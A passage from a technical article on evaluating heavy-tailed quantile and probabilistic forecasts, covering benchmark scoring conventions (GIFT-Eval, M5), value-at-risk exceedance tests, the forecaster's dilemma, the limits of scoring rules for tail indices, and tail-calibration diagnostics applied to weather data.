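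The choice of test changed which differences between methods were significant in forecasts of the South Korean won's exchange rate against the dollar. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods for forecasting the 5% quantile of daily returns, on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. By the Diebold-Mariano test, one GARCH model was significantly better than each of the other nine methods. Three of the nine were rolling windows, which use the quantile of the last 125, 250 or 500 days. The differences in loss between the 500-day window and the GARCH model had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and the window had the larger loss in about 86% of the most extreme cases. With subsampling, the statistic for this pair was 5.23, inside the range consistent with equal accuracy (-2.09 to 6.29), so the difference was no longer significant. The GARCH model's advantage over the other two windows was also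 no longer significant.

The rolling windows still had higher average losses than the GARCH model. The difference came largely from a small number of very bad days, and even 26 years may contain too few of these to measure it reliably.

### Pooling series of different sizes

Pinball loss has the same units as the outcome, so a product that sells a hundred times as much as another will usually have about a hundred times the loss. Forecasters who average over many series have to decide whether they want high-volume series to count for that much more.

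Suppose the shop has a second product whose demand follows the same Pareto distribution scaled down by a factor of 100, so its 90% quantile is 2.15 units (ignoring rounding to whole units). Forecaster A sets the main product's 90% quantile 20% too high and gets the second product's right. Forecaster B gets the main product's right but forecasts twice the true value for the second. The table shows their expected scores under four conventions.

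| Average of the two products' losses | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| In units | 9.25 | 8.81 | B |
| Sum of losses divided by total demand | 0.122 | 0.116 | B |
| Each loss divided by that product's naive error | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| Loss computed on logarithms | 0.079 | 0.097 | A |

B ranks better when the loss is summed in units, because its mistake adds 0.13 units of loss a day and A's adds 1.02. If both products have the same profit margin, the shop should use this ranking. Dividing each forecaster's sum by total demand changes the units but not the order, because the divisor is the same for both.

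The naive error in the third row is the average error of forecasting that each day will repeat the day before. It is 60 units for the main product and 0.6 for the small one. Dividing each product's loss by its naive error puts the losses on the same scale, which suits a forecaster who wants to know which method works better on a typical series. In heavy-tailed data, the naive error is itself unstable. A single spike in a series' history can inflate its naive error so much that its later losses have little effect on the average, while a series with a quiet history and a spike in the test period can dominate the average.

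Computing pinball loss on the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes makes it depend on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a 20% error counts the same for every product. The target is still the τ-quantile, because the logarithm is one of the increasing functions allowed in the class of consistent losses described by Ehm and colleagues. The losses of two forecasts a and b now differ by at most max(τ, 1-τ) × |log a - log b|. If both forecasts are constants times the same volatility, this limit is the same every day, so heavy-tailed volatility no longer makes the loss differences heavy-tailed. Logarithms require positive outcomes, so forecasters of counts that can be zero have to add a constant first, and its size affects how much the smallest series matter. Log scoring doesn't increase power for the Pareto outcome alone, whose scale is constant, and detecting a 20% overstatement of the 99%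 quantile still takes about 5,300 days.

Dividing a series' pinball loss by a number fixed before the outcome, such as the naive error in past data, changes only the weight of that series, so the true quantile still minimises the expected loss. Dividing by the outcome itself lowers the best forecast, because large outcomes then count for less. If the shop divided each day's loss by that day's demand, the forecast with the lowest expected score at the 90% level would be 178 units instead of 215, and demand would exceed it 18% of the time. At the 99% level, the best forecast would be 316 units instead of 464, and demand would exceed it 3.2% of the time. Dividing by the total of many outcomes also biases the forecast, but the bias becomes small as the number of outcomes grows.

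Epidemiologists disagree about the right scale for scoring forecasts. Bracher and colleagues favor giving more weight to large places and epidemic peaks because the public health stakes are highest there. But *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* argues that absolute errors give little weight to predicting an upswing while case numbers are still low, and recommends transforming forecasts and outcomes with an increasing function before scoring them.

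### What published scores include

GIFT-Eval combines several of these conventions. In the calculation Meyer and colleagues describe, the evaluator doubles the pinball loss at each level from 0.1 to 0.9, adds it up over all series and time steps in a task, and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. The average of the nine results is the task's approximate CRPS, which *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) also calls the mean weighted quantile loss. The evaluator then divides each task's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks.

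The division by total absolute outcome cancels in the second step because the naive forecast's score has the same denominator, leaving the ratio of the model's total pinball loss to the naive forecast's. Large series therefore still dominate within a task, but tasks count equally, whatever their units. The choice of baseline does not affect the ranking, because the baseline cancels in the ratio of two models' geometric means.

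A geometric mean limits the effect of a single very bad forecast. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports one model whose CRPS on quarterly data was 120 times the baseline's. Among 97 tasks, one ratio of 120 instead of 1 raises the geometric mean by 5%, but it would add 1.23 to an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is less suitable when a task is short and the quantile level is extreme. In 100 days there is a 37% chance that no demand exceeds the 99% quantile, and a forecast that is too low then gets a better ratio. Compared with an average of losses, the geometric mean gives these lucky tasks more weight relative to the occasional bad one.

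fev-bench, a benchmark that includes tasks with predictors, uses the same nine levels but divides each series' loss by the average seasonal naive error in its own history. It also limits each task's ratio to the baseline to between 0.01 and 100.

The M5 competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast Walmart's sales, also used nine levels but spread them much more widely: 0.005, 0.025, 0.165, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.835, 0.975 and 0.995. Its organisers divided each series' loss by the average size of that series' past day-to-day changes, which removed the units, and then weighted the series by their dollar sales so that commercially important products counted more.

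Epidemic forecasters mostly use the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the field's de facto standard. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23-level version splits into penalties for interval width, underprediction and overprediction, so a reader can see whether a poor score comes from wide intervals or from missed outcomes. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 averaged the pinball loss over all 99 percentiles.

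The table shows how much these choices matter for the Pareto outcome. The last column gives the increase in expected score for a forecaster whose quantiles are correct up to the 90% level and who forecasts 215 units at every higher level.

| Score | Levels | Share of a perfect forecast's score from levels above 0.9 | Increase if all higher quantiles equal the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, fev-bench | 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
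| Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 | 99, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Weighted interval score, 23 levels | 23, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| M5 | 9, from 0.005 to 0.995 | 13% | 11% |

t0-alpha's released software makes this substitution, and the model's GIFT-Eval score is 0.494 with or without exponential tails, even though those tails roughly halved its loss at the 1% and 99% levels. A forecaster who needs a high quantile has to check the loss at that level separately or use a score that gives more weight to the tail.

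### Differences between leaderboard scores

Pooling many series gives more exceedances, but they are not independent. M5 scored tens of thousands of series over the same 28 days, so a holiday or a storm could affect thousands of them together. Bracher and colleagues point out that the Diebold-Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of several places or several horizons at once. A simple precaution is to average the loss differences over all series for each date and test the sequence of daily averages. The sample size is then the number of dates, only 28 for M5.

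Scores at longer horizons tend to be larger and more variable, so they can dominate an average over horizons. Bracher and colleagues suggest also reporting scores for each horizon separately.

Epidemic forecasters often summarise a model by its relative skill, which *EpiFlow* defines as the geometric mean of the ratios between the model's average score and that of each other model. If each ratio uses only the targets that both models forecast, models that skipped different weeks can still be ranked together. But relative skill does not show whether a small advantage would persist.

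Small advantages are common on leaderboards. On GIFT-Eval, t0-beta scores 0.4738 and Toto-2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters, scores 0.4759, less than half a percent higher. Meyer and colleagues counted how often t0-alpha beat five higher-ranked models across the 97 tasks. It beat Chronos-2, whose overall score is 1.8% lower (better), on 43% of tasks, with a confidence interval from 33% to 54%. Only the comparison with Toto-2.0, which t0-alpha beat on 33% of tasks, had an interval that excluded 50%. These comparisons are of the central quantiles, where exceedances are plentiful.

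## Testing calibration in the tail and the limits of scoring rules

Average pinball loss shows which of two quantile forecasts is better, but the better one may still be unreliable. Testing reliability requires comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. In the tail, this comparison depends on only a few exceedances, and no score can assess certain properties of the tail.

### Counting exceedances

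Banks forecast value at risk, a high quantile of their trading losses, and supervisors check the forecasts by counting the days when losses exceeded them. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99% forecast 2.5 times on average. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, puts a bank with four or fewer exceedances in a "green zone" and a bank with ten or more in a "red zone", where supervisors presume that the model is wrong.

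If exceedances are independent, a bank with a correct forecast is in the green zone in 89% of years. A bank whose losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, is in the green zone in 44% of years and in the red zone in 3%.

Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test of the count in 1995. With x exceedances in n days and an intended rate p, the statistic is 2[x·log((x/n)/p) + (n-x)·log((1-x/n)/(1-p))], which measures how much better the observed rate x/n fits the record than p does. The test rejects the forecast at the 5% level if the statistic is above 3.84. For a 99% forecast and 250 days, it does so with seven or more exceedances, or with none. The test detects the bank with the doubled rate in 24% of years. It also rejects a correct forecast in 9.5% of years, mostly because a correct forecast has no exceedances in 8% of years. With 1,000 days, the test detects the doubled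 rate 78% of the time.

Counting exceedances is almost useless at more extreme quantile levels. A correct 99.9% forecast has no exceedances in 78% of years, and a forecast with three times the intended exceedance rate has none in 47%.

The number of exceedances can be right even if they come in clusters, which means that the forecast reacts too slowly when risk rises. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the exceedance rate on days that follow an exceedance with the rate on all other days. Suppose a bank has ten exceedances in 1,000 days, the intended number. If they were independent, only 0.1 of them on average would fall on the day after another. If two do, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 9.0, above the critical value of 3.84. Adding this statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test with a critical value of 5.99.

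The test uses only pairs of consecutive days, so it can miss dependence between exceedances two or three days apart. Both tests can also pass a forecast that ignores relevant information, as the shop's pooled 90% quantile ignores market days. If market days are scattered at random, this forecast's exceedances have the right frequency and no clusters, although most of them fall on market days.

A bank could even pass calibration tests with a meaningless forecast, by reporting an extremely high figure on 99% of days and an extremely low one on the other 1%, chosen at random. Losses would then exceed the forecast on 1% of days, and those days would not cluster. This forecast would have a very high pinball loss, so the two kinds of check work best together.

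### Why scoring only the extreme days rewards exaggeration

Extremes matter most, but scoring forecasts only on the days when an extreme occurred ignores false alarms. The public often judges forecasts this way. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, without asking how many other crises they had predicted that never came.

Suppose the shop judges forecasts of the 90% quantile only on days when demand exceeded 215 units, the true 90% quantile. On those days, demand exceeds q units with probability (q/215)^(-3), which is 10% at q = 464. The forecast with the lowest expected pinball loss is therefore 464 units, which is the 99% quantile of demand on all days. A forecaster who knows about the selection has a reason to exaggerate, and an honest forecaster appears to have forecast too little.

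*Forecaster's Dilemma* names the problem and demonstrates it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and its own mean, and the means are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/3. One forecaster knows each mean and issues the correct distribution. Another always issues the long-run distribution, a standard normal. An "extremist" knows each mean but issues the correct distribution shifted up by 2.5. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better.

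| Forecaster | Absolute error, all outcomes | Absolute error, outcomes above 1.64 | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. An outcome is usually extreme because a high mean and bad luck coincided, and nobody can forecast the luck. When the outcome is 2, the correct forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, 1.17 too high. The effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable, and if the means explain nearly all the variation, the correct forecaster wins even on the extreme cases.

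Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* cites a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that the forecaster's best report is then the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to integrate to 1. If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best report gives no probability to outcomes below the threshold.

The shop can safely test calibration in the tail by selecting days by the forecast instead of the outcome. On the days with the highest forecasts, demand should exceed a calibrated forecast 10% of the time on average. Selecting the days with the highest demand would make even a calibrated forecast look too low, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes.

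### Threshold-weighted scores

A forecaster can emphasise the tail without this bias by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. The CRPS adds up, over all values z, the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared error at each z by a weight w(z), for example 1 above some threshold r and 0 below it. It is proper because each squared error is a proper score for a yes-or-no event, and a sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is proper.

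This score includes every day, so a forecaster who gave a 30% probability to demand above z receives a penalty of 0.09 at that z even if demand stays below it. The last column of the table shows that this restores the correct order, with the extremist scoring far worse than the others. However, the correct forecaster beats the long-run forecaster by only 0.001, because the score compares only their tails, which differ slightly.

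The same idea works for a single quantile. The forecaster replaces every forecast and outcome below r with r and then computes the pinball loss. The result is one of the consistent losses that Gneiting described. It ignores errors below r, and exaggerating the forecast can't lower it on average.

Threshold weighting does little to reveal a missing tail. A forecast that follows the correct Pareto distribution up to 464 units and gives larger demand no probability has an expected CRPS only 0.03% above the minimum. Even when the CRPS puts all its weight on thresholds above 464 units, the gap is only 0.4%, although a single day of demand above that level would prove the forecast wrong.

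Weighted scores also do not always make tests more powerful. *Forecaster's Dilemma* compares a true standard normal distribution with a t distribution of the same variance, using samples with an average of five outcomes in the tail region. When the region was far out, a Diebold-Mariano test based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests based on the weighted scores. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, when one of the two forecasts is the truth, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the two densities at every outcome, and the logarithmic score does almost the same. Weighting discards the evidence from outcomes outside the tail.

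### How the choice of score reorders weather models

The dilemma affects current comparisons of weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with three AI models. It scores single-value forecasts, made up to ten days ahead, of record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022.

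HRES was generally the best model on squared error computed only over record-breaking cases. The AI model Aurora was generally best on a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, and HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models on this measure at longer lead times.

HRES forecast 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred. Of the records it forecast, 65% did not happen, and it missed 47% of those that did. Aurora forecast only 0.38 times as many records as occurred. Of these, 29% did not happen, and it missed 73% of the actual records. AI models trained on squared error or absolute error learn to predict the mean or median, which is rarely a record.

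The threshold-weighted ranking isn't neutral either. The penalty is 3 if the forecast is one degree above the threshold and the outcome one degree below it, but 1 if they are the other way round. A user who fears a missed heatwave more than a false alarm would want the larger penalty on the miss. After removing the effects of miscalibration, Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes. Much of the dispute arises because a single-value forecast does not specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whereas a quantile forecast does so through its level.

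### Why no score can identify the tail index

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecaster cannot score the tail index itself, even with a proper score for the whole distribution. This matters because extrapolation depends heavily on the tail index.

Let G, the true distribution, be that of the Pareto outcome with tail index 3, and let H be a heavier-tailed Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5. A forecaster issues a mixture M that gives weight λ to H and 1-λ to G. Under M, the outcome exceeds y with probability λ·y^(-1.5) + (1-λ)·y^(-3). However small a positive λ is, the first term eventually dominates as y grows, so M has tail index 1.5.

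The expected score barely changes, however. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when the outcomes come from B. The proof takes three steps:

1. Outcomes from M come from H with probability λ and from G otherwise, so S(M, M) = λ·S(M, H) + (1-λ)·S(M, G).
2. The score is proper, so M is at least as good as G when M is true. This gives S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M) = λ·S(G, H) + (1-λ)·S(G, G).
3. For the same reason, S(M, H) ≥ S(H, H). Combining the three relations gives S(M, G) - S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1-λ) × [S(G, H) - S(H, H)].

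The left side is the expected penalty for issuing the mixture instead of the true distribution. The bracket on the right does not depend on λ, so the penalty shrinks to zero as λ does, while the mixture's tail index stays at 1.5.

With λ = 0.001, the mixture raises the expected CRPS of the Pareto outcome by about 0.00000013, from a base of 0.3. Demand above 1,000 units is only 3% more likely under the mixture than under the truth, but demand above 10,000 units is twice as likely and demand above 100,000 units is 33 times as likely. The true probabilities of the last two events are one in a million and one in a billion, so no realistic record contains evidence about them.

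Threshold-weighted scores are proper, so the result applies to them too. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several proper scores together does not help either.

The tail index is not elicitable as a single number. It meets the mixture condition that the variance fails, because mixing two distributions with the same index leaves the index unchanged. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore use a different argument. Let G have index 3 and H have index 1.5, and suppose some loss were strictly consistent for the index. Reporting 3 would then have the lower expected loss when G is true, and reporting 1.5 when H is true. In a mixture of G and H, the difference between the two expected losses changes linearly with the weight on H, so at some mixture the two reports would do equally well. But every such mixture has index 1.5, so reporting 1.5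 would have to be strictly better, which is a contradiction.

They also show that, under mild conditions, scoring the index together with other quantities does not solve the problem. Joint scoring does work for the variance, because a forecaster can score the mean and the mean square and compute the variance from them.

Tail estimates can still be useful, because the result concerns only classes of distributions that include mixtures such as M. If a forecaster assumes that the outcome is exactly Pareto, the median determines the index, and scoring the median is enough. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) above a threshold relies on a weaker assumption of the same kind. Under that assumption, the forecaster can estimate the shape from the data, but a score cannot confirm that the assumption holds beyond the data.

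### Quantiles and expected shortfall

Forecasters usually need the tail index only to calculate something else, such as a 99.9% quantile. Any fixed quantile is still elicitable through the pinball loss, although comparing forecasts of it may require tens of thousands of days of data.

Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the mean of the outcomes beyond a quantile. For the Pareto outcome, the 99% quantile is 464 units and the expected shortfall beyond it is 1.5 times as much, 696 units. Expected shortfall depends on the size of the losses beyond the quantile, whereas an exceedance count treats a loss just above the forecast the same as one ten times as large. Expected shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that it is elicitable jointly with its quantile.

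For a positive expected shortfall, one suitable loss for a quantile forecast q and a shortfall forecast e is

(y + pinball loss/(1-τ))/e + log e

where y is the outcome and the pinball loss is that of q at level τ. Whatever e is, the expected loss is smallest when q is the true τ-quantile, because q enters only through the pinball loss. At that q, the expected value of the term in brackets is the expected shortfall. For the Pareto outcome at the 99% level, it is 1.5 + 0.0546/0.01 = 6.96. If A is this value, A/e + log e is smallest at e = A, so the best report for e is the true expected shortfall.

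The shortfall forecast requires the quantile because the term in brackets has a larger mean at any wrong q. Heavy tails also make comparisons of shortfall forecasts noisier than comparisons of quantile forecasts, because the loss includes the size of each excess. The excesses have infinite variance if the tail index is 2 or lower, and expected shortfall is infinite if the index is 1 or lower.

### Tail calibration

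Because scoring rules evaluate tail forecasts poorly, Allen and colleagues propose checking tail calibration directly. For a high threshold t, they test whether outcomes exceed t as often as forecast and whether the excesses are as large as forecast.

The occurrence ratio measures calibration of frequency by dividing the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio of 2 means that exceedances were twice as common as forecast. The forecaster who gives no probability to demand above 464 units has an infinite ratio at that threshold as soon as demand exceeds it on one day.

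To check the forecast sizes of outcomes above the threshold t, the forecaster computes z = (F(y) - F(t))/(1 - F(t)) for each such outcome y, where F is that day's forecast distribution function. This is the forecast probability that an outcome above t would be no larger than y. The severity ratio is the observed share of z values at or below a chosen level u. If the forecasts are right, the z values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this ratio should be close to u.

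Multiplying the two ratios gives a combined ratio, which the diagnostic plot shows for every u from 0 to 1. A tail-calibrated forecast gives a curve close to the diagonal. The curve's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. Formally, tail calibration requires the curve to approach the diagonal as the threshold t rises towards the upper limit of the outcome, but in practice the forecaster can check only a few high thresholds.

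Suppose a forecaster attaches an exponential tail to the correct 95% quantile of the Pareto outcome, 271 units, and gives the tail the correct average excess. The occurrence ratio at that threshold is 1 on average. But 59% of the z values fall below 0.5, because most excesses are smaller than an exponential tail implies, and 2.8% fall above 0.99, because a few are much larger. The curve therefore rises above the diagonal and then dips below it near the end.

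The forecaster's chance of detecting this miscalibration depends on the number of excesses. With 2,000 days there are about 100, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the observed shares and the diagonal, rejects at the 5% level only if that gap exceeds 0.136. The true gap is about 0.095. The critical value would fall to that level with roughly 200 excesses, or 11 years of data.

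Both ratios are averages over all days, so they can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know which days are market days and picks the market-day or ordinary-day forecast at random, each half of the time. At any threshold above 200 units, the occurrence ratio is 1 on average, and the z values are evenly spread because both kinds of day have the same tail beyond that point. But when the outcomes are grouped by the actual kind of day, the occurrence ratio is 1.78 on market days and 0.22 on ordinary days. Allen and colleagues recommend such grouping when the forecaster knows which information matters. They also suggest ranking forecasts by how much information they can be grouped by and still be tail-calibrated, though this does not rank forecasts that fail the basic check.

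### Extreme rainfall in central Europe

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts started from an ensemble of 51 runs of a physics-based model. They compared the raw ensemble, a smoothed version of it, and two statistical corrections fitted by minimising the CRPS on 20 years of past forecasts. One correction assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other assumed a generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), which can have a heavy tail.

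The raw ensemble was badly calibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved the tail but made overall calibration worse. The logistic and GEV corrections both gave much better overall calibration, but only the GEV forecasts looked calibrated on the tail diagnostic at 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles of past rainfall. The logistic forecasts had tails that were far too light. Their average CRPS was still about 1% better than that of the GEV forecasts, so a forecaster who relied on the CRPS and the usual calibration checks would have chosen the logistic forecasts despite their unreliable tails.

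The GEV forecasts did worse in formal tests than in the plots. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, a binomial test of the number of exceedances gave p-values of 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of the z values, which checks the sizes of the exceedances, gave 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83. At the 5% level, the tests therefore rejected the forecast sizes at the lower two thresholds and the forecast frequency at 15 millimetres. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat all the forecasts as independent although a single storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations. With more than 2,000 outcomes above 5 millimetres, the tests can also detect errors too small to matter. The other three methods had p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 millimetres.

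### Training for tail calibration

A model can also be trained to reduce tail miscalibration. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, added a penalty for it to the CRPS when training models to forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. The penalty is the average distance between the diagonal and a curve that combines the occurrence ratio with the quantiles of the z values. The true distribution has a penalty of zero, so it still minimises the expected loss. They also tried adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5% quantile.

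They used three increasingly flexible kinds of model. The first was a truncated normal distribution whose location and scale depend linearly on the weather forecast, the second was a neural network with the same type of output, and the third was a generative network, which draws samples without assuming a distribution. None was calibrated in the tail when trained on the CRPS alone. The table shows the changes from that baseline on test data from January 2021 to March 2022, with the added term multiplied by 5. Negative changes are improvements.

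| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | +4.77% | +187% | -65% |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +0.09% | +14% | -45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +0.12% | +16% | -2% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +0.11% | -10% | -49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +0.98% | +42% | -57% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +0.15% | -1% | -49% |

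The threshold-weighted CRPS roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. The direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration further in two of the models but also reduced accuracy more. The 187% increase in the linear model's overall miscalibration looks worse than it is, because that miscalibration was small to begin with and tail miscalibration fell by more in absolute terms.

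The downside probably comes partly from the truncated normal distribution, whose tail is always light. The linear model can only make extreme winds more likely by shifting or widening the whole distribution, and the penalty made its forecasts slightly too wide. A separate tail model could change only the tail, but none of the three models had one.

Wessel and colleagues also trained each network 100 times with different random starting points. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but the neural network's tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. Choosing a version by its CRPS therefore leaves its tail calibration to chance. Both added terms narrowed the range and helped most where the original tail calibration was worst, but they sometimes made it slightly worse where it was already good.

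Penalising only the z values, without the occurrence ratio, made the sizes of the excesses better calibrated but severely worsened every other measure. The penalty then did not correct errors in how often the model predicted strong winds.
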